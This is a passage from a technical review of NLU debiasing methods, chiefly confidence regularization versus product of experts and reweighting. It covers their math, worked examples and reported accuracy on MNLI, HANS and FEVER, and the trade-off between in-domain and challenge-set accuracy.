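The bias-only model must not fit the training labels too closely. Clark and colleagues point out that it could overfit because it learns from the same training set as the main model. If it memorized the labels, nearly every example would have a β close to 1, and nearly every soft label would be close to uniform. A classifier with a few features can hardly memorize 392,000 pairs, but BERT can memorize many of them. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama and colleagues later used a copy of BERT as the bias-only model, trained it on a small random sample, and computed β only for the remaining examples.

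### The scaling as a temperature

Suppose the teacher gives a pair probabilities of 0.96 for entailment, 0.03 for neutral and 0.01 for contradiction, and β is 0.8. Raising these to the power 1 − β, or 0.2, gives 0.992, 0.496 and 0.398. Dividing each by their sum, 1.886, gives a soft label of about (0.53, 0.26, 0.21). With a β of 0.3, the soft label would be about (0.89, 0.08, 0.04).

| Bias weight β | Power 1 − β | Temperature 1/(1 − β) | Soft label |
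|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.89, 0.08, 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.78, 0.14, 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.53, 0.26, 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.43, 0.30, 0.27 |

The temperatures in the table come from rewriting the formula. The teacher's probabilities are the softmax of its scores z, so tⱼ is proportional to exp(zⱼ), and

tⱼ^(1 − β) ∝ exp((1 − β) zⱼ) = exp(zⱼ / T), with T = 1/(1 − β).

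This is the temperature scaling that Guo and colleagues used for calibration, except that each training example has its own temperature. The scaling raises the odds between any two labels to the power 1 − β. When β is 0.8, the teacher's 32-to-1 odds of entailment against neutral fall to 32^0.2, or 2 to 1.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove several properties of temperature scaling that carry over to the soft labels. (Their β is the inverse temperature, which corresponds to 1 − β here.) Raising the temperature always raises the entropy of a classifier's output, unless the output is already uniform. Among all distributions with a given entropy, the scaled one is closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence, provided the original has a single most likely label and no zero probabilities. So, for a given increase in entropy, raising the teacher's probabilities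 to a power changes its output least. The theorem does not determine how much less certain the teacher should be on a given example. A power of (1 − β)² would also leave the teacher's output unchanged at β = 0 and flatten it completely at β = 1, but it would flatten the output more at every value in between.

Confidence regularization also softens the teacher's predictions when the bias cue is uninformative. For such a pair, the bias-only model should give each of the three labels a probability of a third, which makes the temperature 1.5 and lowers the teacher's 0.96 to 0.87. In QQP, which has two labels, the temperature is 2. The teacher's probabilities stay close to their original values only when the bias cue clearly points to a wrong label. Product of experts, in contrast, reduces to ordinary training when the cue is uninformative, as He and colleagues showed.

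Soft labels became popular as a way to compress networks. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) argue that the probabilities of the wrong labels are informative. A network that recognizes a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but still a far larger one than "carrot". When they trained a small network to match a large network's softened outputs as well as classify handwritten digits, its test errors fell from 146 to 74, close to the large network's 67. Confidence regularization uses the same kind of information. The soft label for the example pair ranks neutral above contradiction, whereas label smoothing would give them equal probability.

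However, Hinton and colleagues apply the high temperature to both networks during training and set it back to 1 for the student afterwards. A student that matches its teacher has the same scores, so it is just as confident at test time. Confidence regularization raises the temperature of the teacher's outputs only. A main model that matches these outputs has scores 1 − β times as large as the teacher's, up to an additive constant, so it stays less confident than the teacher on biased examples after training.

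Utama and colleagues describe confidence regularization as free of hyperparameters, because β sets the strength of the scaling for each example and leaves no constant to tune. They see this as an advantage because most challenge sets come without development data. Learned-mixin needs a weight for its entropy penalty, and Clark and colleagues chose values ranging from 0.005 to 2.0 depending on the dataset. But researchers who use confidence regularization still have to choose the bias-only model's features, how long to train it and the usual fine-tuning settings. The exponent 1 − β is also a choice, though Utama and colleagues fixed it in advance.

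Their later version for unknown biases added optional annealing, because its bias-only model tends to mark more examples as biased. Annealing weakens that model's influence over the course of training by raising its probabilities to a power that falls steadily from 1 to a constant minimum a, then rescaling them. If a is 0, the probabilities end up uniform. Reweighting and product of experts then amount to ordinary training, except that reweighting multiplies the loss by a constant. Confidence regularization still differs from ordinary training, because a uniform bias-only model with three labels implies a temperature of 1.5 for every example.

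### Why a perfect fit would change no predictions

The scaling never changes the order of the labels. If the teacher gives one label a higher probability than another, the first probability stays higher after both are raised to the same positive power and divided by the same sum. The power is positive whenever β is below 1, which is always true in theory because a softmax output never reaches 1.

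For a single example, the loss in step 4 is lowest when the main model's probabilities equal the soft label. If the same sentence pair occurs several times with different labels because annotators disagreed, β will differ between occurrences, and the total loss over them is lowest when the main model outputs the average of the soft labels. But the teacher's output depends only on the sentences, so it is the same each time. All the soft labels therefore give the same ranking of the labels, and so does their average. For instance, the average of (0.89, 0.08, 0.04) and (0.53, 0.26, 0.21) is about (0.71, 0.17, 0.12).

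The formula implies that a main model with a perfect fit on in-domain inputs would predict the same labels as the teacher on them. Its in-domain accuracy would therefore equal the teacher's, regardless of the bias or the quality of the bias-only model. This is a reason to expect the method to preserve in-domain accuracy, although a real network trained on very flat soft labels may fall well short of a perfect fit.

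Product of experts has no such guarantee. Xiong and colleagues show that its loss is lowest when the main model's probabilities are proportional to

P(y | x) / b(y)

where P(y | x) is the true probability of label y for input x in the training data and b(y) is the bias-only model's probability. Take an ambiguous pair that annotators would label as entailment 70% of the time, neutral 20% and contradiction 10%, and suppose the bias-only model outputs 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Division gives 0.78, 4 and 2, or 0.11, 0.59 and 0.30 after rescaling. The main model should now predict neutral, although entailment would be right far more often on in-domain data. Confidence regularization with a teacher that outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) gives a soft label of about (0.37, 0.33, 0.30), which still favors entailment, if only just.

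For two equally common labels, Xiong and colleagues prove that the prediction changes exactly when the bias-only model overestimates the probability of the more likely label. The prediction therefore usually stays the same when one label is clearly correct. If the true probabilities are 0.96 for entailment and 0.03 and 0.01 for the other two labels, and the bias-only model gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the best main model would still choose entailment, with a probability of 0.75.

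Mattei and Loureiro's results explain why the two methods differ here. They prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of scores or log-probabilities that never changes which label ranks highest. Dividing each label's probability by b(y) is the same as subtracting log b(y) from its log-probability. When the amount subtracted differs between labels, the prediction must therefore change for some inputs.

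### How the main model can become more robust than its teacher

The teacher is an ordinary BERT model that relies on the bias, so a main model that copied its predictions everywhere would fail on HANS just as often. The gains on challenge sets must therefore come from how a finite model generalizes from the soft labels, including any failure to fit them.

The same puzzle exists for self-distillation in general. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, note that a student can outperform a teacher with the same architecture only by failing to match it. They found that students do fail to match their teachers, including in a text classification task, even though they have the capacity to do so. When they added artificial images to the distillation data for a 56-layer image network, the student agreed with its teacher more often, but its test accuracy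 fell. A very small network trained on handwritten digits matched its teacher on over 99% of test images, and self-distillation did not improve its accuracy.

A small linear model shows how the main model can match the teacher on every training example and still differ from it on new ones. The two labels are entailment and non-entailment, and a pair's score is the log odds of entailment, so a positive score means entailment. Overlap adds o to the score. Sentence structure adds s if it supports entailment and subtracts s if it does not. Suppose the teacher gives overlapping pairs a score of 4 when they are entailments and −1 when they are not. Then o + s = 4 and o − s = −1, so o is 1.5 and s is 2.5.

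The bias-only model, whose only input is the overlap, gives all these pairs a 0.8 probability of entailment. β is therefore 0.8 for the entailments and 0.2 for the exceptions. With two labels, the scaling multiplies the score by 1 − β, which turns 4 into 0.8 and −1 into −0.8. The main model fits both values with o = 0 and s = 0.8, so it predicts the same label as the teacher on every training pair without using overlap.

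The teacher and the main model disagree on a new pair with full overlap and only half as much structural evidence against entailment. The teacher's score is 1.5 − 1.25 = 0.25, so it wrongly predicts entailment. The main model correctly predicts non-entailment, with a score of −0.4.

The example works because the teacher was already more confident on the biased pairs, as the argument about overconfidence assumes. If its scores had been 4 and −4, the teacher would not have been relying on overlap, and the soft labels would have introduced a new error. The targets would be 0.8 and −3.2, which the main model fits with o = −1.2 and s = 2, so overlap would count against entailment. A network as large as BERT does not have to adopt either solution, since it can fit many exceptions individually without changing its general response to overlap.

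In the favorable case, the soft labels give the biased pairs and the exceptions the same margin, 0.8. Puli and colleagues proved that a linear model uses only the core cue in their artificial task when the margins are equal. They did not study confidence regularization, so their work makes the mechanism plausible but does not show that it operates in BERT.

*On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) compared the probabilities of student and teacher models example by example in more than 20 distillation settings. The students mostly exaggerated their teachers' confidence, and in most of the language tasks they were even more confident than the teacher where the teacher was already confident. If this also holds for flattened soft labels, the main model will end up more confident on biased examples than β is meant to make it.

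Nagarajan and colleagues trace the exaggeration to gradient descent, which learns the strongest directions of variation in the data first. For linear regression, they show that after a training time τ the share learned along a direction of strength λ is

1 − e^(−λτ)

and that a student's share is this quantity multiplied by the teacher's share. With a training time of 3 for both models, the teacher learns 95% along a direction of strength 1 and 26% along one of strength 0.1. The student learns 90% and 7%. Distillation thus shifts a model further towards whatever is quickest to learn, and in a biased dataset that is often the bias cue. On this account, self-distillation alone should make matters worse, yet in the experiments of Utama and colleagues it raised accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 64.4%. The result for linear regression evidently misses something about BERT, or about what HANS measures.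 Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that future work could adjust the temperature for each example to steer how students deviate, which confidence regularization does by means of β.

### Where the training signal stops

Utama and colleagues contrast their method with product of experts, which they say gives a model little incentive to learn from biased examples. The gradients show how large the difference is. For soft labels, the gradient of the loss on the main model's score for label j is

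pⱼ − qⱼ

and a negative value means that training raises the score. For product of experts, the gradient on the correct label's score is the combined probability of that label minus one. For reweighting, it is (1 − β)(p(y) − 1).

In the earlier example pair, β is 0.8, the bias-only probabilities are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the teacher output is (0.96, 0.03, 0.01). The table shows the gradient with respect to the correct label's score when the main model gives that label a probability of 0.33 (a uniform guess), 0.53 or 0.90.

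| Method | p(y) = 0.33 | p(y) = 0.53 | p(y) = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.67 | −0.47 | −0.10 |
| Example reweighting | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| Product of experts | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Confidence regularization | −0.19 | 0.00 | +0.37 |

When the main model starts from uniform predictions, confidence regularization and product of experts push it towards the correct label almost equally hard, and both push far less than ordinary training. How close the two are depends partly on the teacher. If the teacher had given the correct label 0.998 and the others 0.001 each, the soft label would be 0.67 for the correct one and the initial gradient would be −0.33, so a very confident teacher preserves more of the signal. Confidence regularization also reflects the different probabilities the teacher gave the wrong labels, so it lowers the score for contradiction faster than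 the score for neutral, while product of experts lowers both at the same rate.

The larger difference is that, under confidence regularization, a biased example itself limits the main model's confidence. The example pulls the model towards its label only until the model's confidence reaches 0.53, and above that it pulls the confidence back down. This limit would apply even if the training data contained no exceptions to the bias. Under product of experts, a biased example always pulls the model towards its label, though more and more weakly, so only examples with other labels can hold the model's confidence down.

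As β approaches 1, both methods stop training the main model to predict the label. At a β of 0.99, the initial gradient is −0.010 for product of experts and −0.009 for confidence regularization with the original teacher. Under product of experts, the main model's probabilities for the example then depend on what it learns from other examples, whereas confidence regularization trains it to give every label almost the same probability.

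## The view that in-domain accuracy falls because training signal is discarded

In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama and colleagues argue that earlier methods lose in-domain accuracy because they reduce the training signal from biased examples. They say product of experts gives the main model so little incentive to solve these examples that the training set effectively shrinks. The model then cannot reach its best accuracy on the original data and may become biased in some other way. Confidence regularization should avoid this loss because the model still has a target to learn for every example.

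On this view, the trade-off is a side effect of earlier methods discarding training signal from biased examples. Recovering that signal should therefore restore in-domain accuracy, and this should be possible without making the model rely on the bias again.

### Results on MNLI and FEVER

Utama and colleagues compared confidence regularization with product of experts and learned-mixin, using BERT-base as the main model. They trained each model five times, because scores on challenge sets vary a good deal between runs, and gave all three methods the same bias-only model. On MNLI they ran the comparison twice, once with the overlap features and once with the hypothesis-only model, and tested each debiased model only on the challenge set for the bias it was trained to avoid. They left learned-mixin's penalty at its default strength.

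The table gives accuracy in percent, with the matched versions of the MNLI sets.

| Method | Bias-only model | MNLI development | MNLI test | HANS | MNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | none | 84.3 | 84.6 | 61.1 | 76.8 |
| Learned-mixin | overlap | 84.0 | 84.3 | 64.9 | – |
| Product of experts | overlap | 82.8 | 83.0 | 69.2 | – |
| Confidence regularization | overlap | 84.3 | 84.7 | 69.1 | – |
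| Learned-mixin | hypothesis-only | 80.5 | 79.5 | – | 79.2 |
| Product of experts | hypothesis-only | 83.5 | 82.8 | – | 79.8 |
| Confidence regularization | hypothesis-only | 84.6 | 84.1 | – | 78.3 |

With the overlap features, confidence regularization and product of experts did equally well on HANS, but only product of experts lost accuracy on the MNLI test set, by 1.6 points. Utama and colleagues report a HANS gain of 7 points in their abstract, though their scores differ by 8. Almost all of the gain came from two of the three groups of HANS pairs. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 66.5% where the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and from 57.9% to 67.2% where it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. Where the hypothesis only reuses words from the premise, accuracy rose from 72.4% to 73.3%.

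The comparison on MNLI-hard is less favorable to confidence regularization, which gained 1.5 points there, while product of experts gained 3.0. The in-domain test scores are hard to interpret. Confidence regularization scored 0.5 points below ordinary BERT on the matched test set but 0.9 above it on the mismatched one, where even product of experts beat BERT by 0.8. Each test score comes from a single run because the test server limited submissions. The development scores, which average five runs, are more consistent. On both development sets, product of experts lost 0.8 to 0.9 points and confidence regularization gained 0.3.

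For FEVER, Utama and colleagues tested on two versions of FEVER-Symmetric and added the reweighting method of Schuster and colleagues to the comparison.

| Method | FEVER development | Symmetric, version 1 | Symmetric, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 85.8 | 57.9 | 64.4 |
| Learned-mixin | 83.1 | 60.4 | 64.9 |
| Product of experts | 83.3 | 61.7 | 65.5 |
| Reweighting | 85.5 | 61.7 | 66.5 |
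| Confidence regularization | 86.4 | 60.5 | 66.2 |

On FEVER, confidence regularization again kept its in-domain accuracy, while product of experts lost 2.5 points. (On QQP, every method lost accuracy, including confidence regularization.) But reweighting lost only 0.3 points on FEVER and gained at least as much as confidence regularization on both challenge sets. This reweighting method, from Schuster and colleagues, does not push the loss of biased examples towards zero, so its small drop in accuracy is compatible with the view that accuracy falls because training signal is discarded. The result also means that a model can keep most of its in-domain accuracy without a teacher or soft labels.

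### The share that comes from self-distillation

Confidence regularization treats biased examples differently from product of experts and, unlike product of experts, has its main model learn from a teacher. Utama and colleagues therefore tested the parts of the method separately on MNLI and HANS.

| Training | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.3 | 61.1 |
| Self-distillation without scaling | 84.6 | 64.4 |
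| Reweighting by the scaled teacher | 84.7 | 65.3 |
| Full confidence regularization | 84.3 | 69.1 |

Self-distillation uses no information about bias, yet it supplied 3.3 of the 8 points gained on HANS. Adding the scaling supplied the other 4.7 points and brought MNLI accuracy back down from 84.6% to 84.3%. This 0.3-point drop is no larger than the usual variation between runs. If the drop is real, however, the scaling slightly lowers in-domain accuracy, and the gain from distillation offsets the loss. A comparison with a distilled version of product of experts would have helped to separate the two effects, but Utama and colleagues did not run one.

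The reweighting variant in this table uses the ordinary labels and weights each example's loss by the scaled teacher's probability for the correct label, divided by the sum of these probabilities in the batch. If the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.96 and the other two labels 0.03 and 0.01, scaling changes the 0.96 to 0.53 when β is 0.8 and to 0.94 when β is 0.1. The more biased example, with a β of 0.8, therefore counts slightly more than half as much as the other. With weights of 1 − β, it would count less than a quarter as much. This mild down-weighting evidently did not harm in-domain accuracy. The weights are also low for examples that the teacher got wrong, some of which are probably mislabelled, so the variant's slight lead over ordinary BERT may have little to do with bias.

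The distinction between discarding and retaining training signal is also less sharp than it sounds. Early in training, confidence regularization can push the main model towards a biased example's label about as weakly as product of experts does. The two methods differ mainly in the point at which they stop pushing.

### Returning what the model lost

Utama and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from a product-of-experts model trained on MNLI to improve accuracy on HANS. Most of the in-domain accuracy it lost was on biased examples. When they multiplied its probabilities by the bias-only model's at test time, in-domain accuracy returned to that of ordinary BERT, but accuracy on HANS also fell back to its original poor level.

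Two made-up examples show why both happen. Suppose the main model gives an overlapping pair that is an entailment probabilities of 0.3 for entailment, 0.4 for neutral and 0.3 for contradiction. The bias-only model gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Multiplying the two and rescaling puts 0.77 on entailment, which corrects the main model's mistake. On a HANS pair that is not an entailment, the main model might rightly give 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The bias-only model gives the same probabilities as before because the overlap is the same, so the product wrongly puts 0.67 on entailment.

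The experiment shows where accuracy is lost but not why. Multiplying the probabilities does not change the main model or train it further on biased examples, so the recovered accuracy comes from the overlap cue itself. Accuracy would recover in the same way if the main model had learned everything it could from the biased examples but no longer used a cue that helps in-domain.

**Adding the ordinary loss.** A better test returns the signal during training and leaves the bias-only model out at test time. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, did this with product of experts. Their bias-only model was a very small version of BERT with 4 million parameters, against 110 million for the main model. They trained it on the same data without telling it what the bias was, and it picked up both the overlap cue and the negation cue. To give the muted examples some of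 their signal back, they added the ordinary loss with a weight of 0.3:

loss = −log p̂(y) − 0.3 log p(y)

Here p̂ is the combined prediction and p the main model's own. The scores are averages over six runs.

| Training | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.52 | 98.12 | 26.74 |
| Product of experts | 81.35 | 81.13 | 56.41 |
| Product of experts plus ordinary loss | 83.32 | 94.51 | 41.35 |

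The ordinary loss recovered about 2 of the 3.2 points lost on MNLI but removed half of the gain on the non-entailed pairs. Accuracy on all of HANS fell by less than a point, from 68.8% to 67.9%, because the model did much better on the entailed pairs. It had become more likely to answer "entailment" for any pair whose sentences overlap. Some of the recovery on MNLI may therefore come from the model using the overlap cue again rather than learning the task better.

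Question answering gives the explanation clearer support. On SQuAD, where a model has to find the answer to a question in a passage, Sanh and colleagues measured an F1 score (a measure of agreement with the correct answer) of 88.7 for ordinary BERT, 83.1 for product of experts, and 86.5 for product of experts with the ordinary loss added. Adding the ordinary loss also raised scores on two challenge sets whose passages contain an extra, distracting sentence, from 54.9 to 56.8 on one and from 58.4 to 61.0 on the other. One would expect gains on both kinds of test if product of experts had been discarding useful information. Sanh and colleagues suggest that the small model had learned more of the real task on SQuAD than on MNLI, so removing its whole contribution removed too much.

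In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama and colleagues added annealing, which gradually returns weight to the biased examples. It raises the bias-only model's probabilities to a power that falls from 1 to an end value a during training. Suppose the bias-only model gives an example's three labels probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the first label is correct. Under example reweighting, the example's loss is multiplied by 0.02 at the start of training. By the end, the multiplier is 0.05 if a is 0.8, 0.11 if a is 0.6 and 0.67 if a is 0.

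Utama and colleagues set a to 0.8 in their main experiments. Their bias-only model, a copy of BERT trained on a small sample, reduces the training signal from more examples than the overlap features do, so in-domain accuracy falls further. Ordinary BERT scored 84.5% on MNLI and 61.5% on HANS in this study.

| Method | MNLI without annealing | MNLI with annealing | HANS without annealing | HANS with annealing |
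|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | 80.7 | 81.9 | 68.5 | 66.8 |
| Example reweighting | 81.4 | 82.3 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
| Confidence regularization | 83.9 | 84.3 | 67.7 | 67.1 |

In-domain accuracy rose for all three methods, and most for product of experts, which had lost the most. Only reweighting also improved on HANS. When Utama and colleagues lowered the end value, a, for reweighting on QQP, scores on the challenge set fell. They considered the compromise reasonable down to an a of 0.6, but at 0 the score was back at the level of ordinary training. They conclude that a model can still learn the bias from examples that regain their weight only late in training.

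That result limits how far annealing can support the discarded-signal explanation. With ordinary labels, each biased example provides evidence about the task but also encourages the model to use the bias cue, and raising the example's weight strengthens both effects. FEVER is an exception to the whole pattern, because down-weighting examples did not reduce in-domain accuracy there. Reweighting without annealing scored 87.2% on the development set, 1.6 points above ordinary BERT, and adding annealing barely changed the score, to 87.1%.

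### The number of examples and their kind

If accuracy fell only because the model had fewer examples to learn from, dropping examples at random should lower it too. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) reports that a model trained on a random third of MNLI was within 1% of one trained on all of it. By that measure, a method would have to discard more than two thirds of the data to cause the 1.5-point drop seen with product of experts on the development set.

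BERT-base seems to need the data more. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) trained it on random subsets of MNLI and measured 74.7% accuracy with 17,748 examples, 79.9% with 63,390 and 84.5% with all 392,703. If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples between the last two points, a 1.5-point drop in accuracy corresponds to losing about 45% of the data. The overlap model of Utama and colleagues predicted only 12% of MNLI examples with a confidence above 0.8. Product of experts also weakens the signal from examples with a moderate β, so the true reduction is larger than 12%, but it seems unlikely to reach 45%.

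The kind of example matters far more than the number. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues looked for "forgettable" examples, which a network either never learns during training or learns and later gets wrong again. They identified them using shallow networks, whose forgettable examples include an unusually large share of exceptions to the overlap and negation cues. BERT trained only on 63,390 forgettable examples scored 68.2% on MNLI, 11.7 points below BERT trained on a random set of the same size, but it scored 55.4% on HANS against the other model's 51.8%. Hard examples alone therefore seem to be a poor basis for learning the task. This makes it more plausible that reducing the influence of easy examples lowers in-domain accuracy by making the training set unrepresentative than by making it smaller.

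But in-domain accuracy can fall even when a model has received the full training signal. In their main experiment, Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues first trained BERT on all of MNLI for three passes with the ordinary loss, so it learned from every biased example at full weight. They then trained it for three more passes on only the forgettable examples, at a lower learning rate. MNLI accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.1%, while HANS accuracy rose from 62.9% to 70.5%. Extra training on the same number of random examples changed little (84.3% and 63.6%), so the additional passes did not cause the drop. The model may have forgotten part of what it had learned once the biased examples were removed. Consistent with this, when the second stage used about 200,000 examples that were forgettable for a model with overlap features, MNLI accuracy fell only to 83.9% and HANS accuracy still rose to 69.5%.

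On FEVER, the same two-stage training raised in-domain accuracy from 86.1% to 87.1% and scores on the two symmetric sets by 3.3 and 2.3 points. If favoring hard examples generally lowered in-domain accuracy, it would have done so here too.

Sanh and colleagues found a more extreme case when they varied the size of the bias-only model. A larger one answers more of the training examples correctly and with confidence, so product of experts reduces the training signal from more of them. When the bias-only model had 41 million parameters, the main model's accuracy on MNLI fell to 28%. Lost signal explains part of this drop, but a model that had only learned too little should do no worse than guessing, which gives about 33%. The main model also scored 97% on the non-entailed HANS pairs and 3% on the entailed ones. It had apparently learned to contradict the bias-only model. The examples that still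 produced large gradients were mostly ones the bias-only model got wrong, where the opposite answer is often right.

### Whether the muted examples were worth keeping

All these methods assume that a main model will solve a biased example in the same superficial way as the bias-only model. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don’t Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested this assumption on MNLI and FEVER. They compared an ordinary BERT main model with two kinds of bias-only model: a BERT model that read only the hypothesis or claim, and the small BERT that Sanh and colleagues had used. They examined the "easy" examples, which the main model and the bias-only model both labelled correctly. These made up 55% to 67% of the validation data.

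To find out which words a model relied on, they removed one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

effect of token j = score of the correct label with the full input − its score without token j

This gives each model a list of effects for every example. The cosine similarity between the two lists measures how similar the models' evidence is, and it equals 1 when the effects are proportional. Suppose removing "never" lowers the bias-only model's score by 3.0 and removing "worked" lowers it by 0.2, while the same removals lower the main model's score by 1.5 and 1.6. The similarity for these two tokens is then 0.73. In a real example of this form from the paper, the bias-only model predicted contradiction mostly from "never" in the hypothesis, whereas the main model also used "worked" in the premise and the whole phrase "never worked".

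Two annotators then inspected 250 examples for each combination of dataset and bias-only model and judged whether the two models had used similar evidence. They agreed on 88% to 90% of the examples they both labelled. When an example they judged similar was compared with one they judged different, the similar one had the higher cosine similarity 93% to 97% of the time. Amirkhani and Pilehvar used the judgments to set a cosine similarity threshold and applied it to all easy examples.

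| Dataset | Bias-only model | Share of easy examples handled differently |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | hypothesis-only | 32.0% |
| MNLI | small BERT | 32.4% |
| FEVER | claim-only | 30.0% |
| FEVER | small BERT | 49.5% |

They conclude that muting every example the bias-only model can solve wastes training data. On FEVER, the waste was greatest for claims that the evidence supports. For refuted claims, the main model mostly relied on the same cues as the bias-only model, so they suggest muting supported claims less.

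The results show that whether a bias-only model answers an example correctly is a crude sign of how BERT solves it. They do not show that BERT learns the task from the examples it handles differently, since, as Amirkhani and Pilehvar point out, it may be using another bias. They also trained no debiased models, so we cannot calculate from their shares how many points of accuracy debiasing loses.

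Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, supplied the missing training experiment. They measured during training how similar the main model's evidence was to the bias-only model's, this time from gradients with respect to the input, and let the similarity ρ decide how to treat each example:

loss = ρ* × product-of-experts loss + α (1 − ρ*) × ordinary loss

The constant α sets the strength of the ordinary loss. The term ρ* is the similarity ρ, moved towards 1 when the combined prediction gives the correct label a low probability. An example therefore stays down-weighted if both models solve it in the same way, but regains much of its ordinary loss if they solve it differently.

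They reran the earlier methods for comparison because the published code gave results that differed markedly from the published scores. In their runs, the two methods of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues gained 0.8 and 3.3 points on HANS. Differences of a point or two between separate papers therefore deserve little weight. The scores below all come from the same study and are averages of six runs with BERT-base.

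| Training | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.71 | 62.85 |
| Product of experts | 81.10 | 68.04 |
| Ordinary loss added for all examples | 83.34 | 66.56 |
| Ordinary loss added according to similarity | 82.81 | 68.06 |

Restoring the training signal selectively recovered 1.7 of the 3.6 points of MNLI accuracy lost relative to ordinary BERT and left the HANS score unchanged. This is the best evidence on MNLI that product of experts discards examples that a model could learn from without becoming more biased. Adding the ordinary loss on every example recovered 2.2 points but lowered the HANS score by 1.5 points, which is about as much as the scores vary between runs.

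On FEVER, Modarressi and colleagues could recover all the lost in-domain accuracy, but not because they selected examples by similarity. With a claim-only bias-only model, adding the ordinary loss for all examples gave 86.09% in-domain and 65.18% on FEVER-Symmetric, compared with 85.19% and 56.51% for ordinary BERT. Selecting examples by similarity instead raised the symmetric score to 66.97% but lowered the in-domain score to 85.48%. The choice of bias-only model mattered at least as much as the selection. With the small BERT in place of the claim-only model, adding the ordinary loss for all examples gave only 85.29% and 62.55%.

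## The view that some in-domain loss is unavoidable

One explanation for the in-domain loss is that part of the model's accuracy came from the bias cue. The cue predicts the label on in-domain data, so a model that ignores it loses information, and further training on the other evidence may not make up for that. If the loss instead occurs because debiasing methods discard training signal, a better method could avoid it.

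### A worked example with two cues

Suppose that half of sentence pairs are entailments and half are not, and that a classifier sees only two cues, each pointing to one of the two labels. The core cue is right 80% of the time and the bias cue 90%, and the cues are independent given the label. Both cues are then right on 72% of pairs and both are wrong on 2%. They disagree on the other 26%, made up of 18% of all pairs where the bias cue is right and 8% where the core cue is right.

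When the cues disagree, the better guess is the label that the bias cue points to. The best in-domain classifier therefore follows the bias cue everywhere and scores 90%, while a classifier that uses only the core cue scores 80%. On out-of-domain data where the bias cue is right only 10% of the time, the same two classifiers score 10% and 80%. Swapping the in-domain reliability of the cues removes the conflict:

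| Core cue right | Bias cue right in-domain | Best in-domain classifier: in-domain | Best in-domain classifier: out-of-domain | Core-only classifier: in-domain | Core-only classifier: out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

With the cues in the top row, no classifier or ensemble of classifiers can do best on both in-domain and out-of-domain data. When the bias cue points to entailment and the core cue to non-entailment, entailment is the correct label for 69% of pairs in-domain but only 3% out-of-domain. A classifier whose only inputs are the two cues has to give these pairs the same label in both domains.

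The general condition follows from adding up the evidence. If the core cue is right with probability a and the bias cue with probability b, their weights on the log-odds scale are

log(a / (1 − a)) and log(b / (1 − b))

and the classifier should follow the heavier cue when they disagree. A core cue with a = 0.8 weighs 1.39, and a bias cue with b = 0.9 weighs 2.20. Ignoring the bias cue costs b − a in accuracy if b is larger than a, and nothing otherwise. In other words, accuracy must fall only where the bias cue outweighs the core cue. Even where it doesn't, the bias cue still affects how confident the classifier should be. With a core cue that is right 90% of the time and a bias cue that is right 80% of the time, the correct confidence is 0.97 when they agree and 0.69 when they disagree. Cross-entropy therefore rewards a model for using the bias cue even when the cue never changes a prediction.

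In real text, the core cue is clear in some examples and faint in others, so its reliability has to be compared with the bias cue's example by example. Suppose the core cue is right 99% of the time on four fifths of the pairs and 60% of the time on the remaining, unclear fifth, while the bias cue is right 80% of the time throughout. A classifier that uses only the core cue is 91.2% accurate, well above the bias cue's 80%. But a classifier that switches to the bias cue on the unclear pairs is 95.2% accurate, so ignoring the bias cue lowers accuracy by 4 points, all from the unclear pairs.

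In MNLI, all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise in 2,419 of the 392,000 training pairs, or 0.6%. If the share is similar in the test data, the information lost by ignoring complete overlap can lower accuracy by at most about 0.6 points. Product of experts with the overlap features lowered development-set accuracy by 1.5 points, so more than half of that drop would have to come from weaker forms of overlap or from something else.

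The example also assumes that the cues can be separated from the core evidence, but negation words are both. Removing "never" from "The committee never approved the plan" reverses the meaning, so a model has to use the word to interpret the sentence. It should not, however, predict contradiction just because the word appears. A method that suppresses the word altogether would lower accuracy by removing core evidence along with the bias.

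### Where the conflict is built into the data

Colored MNIST matches the two-cue example because shape alone gives at most 75% accuracy, while color agrees with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images. A network that ignores color must therefore lose in-domain accuracy. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a version in which baseline methods were highly accurate in the settings called +90% and +80%, where color usually agreed with the label, but did poorly where the link was reversed. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports a similar result with artificial cues. When the cue was extremely strong, models trained in the ordinary way relied on it completely and did worse than chance once the link was flipped. Methods designed for robustness did better,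 but still fell far short of a model trained without the cue.

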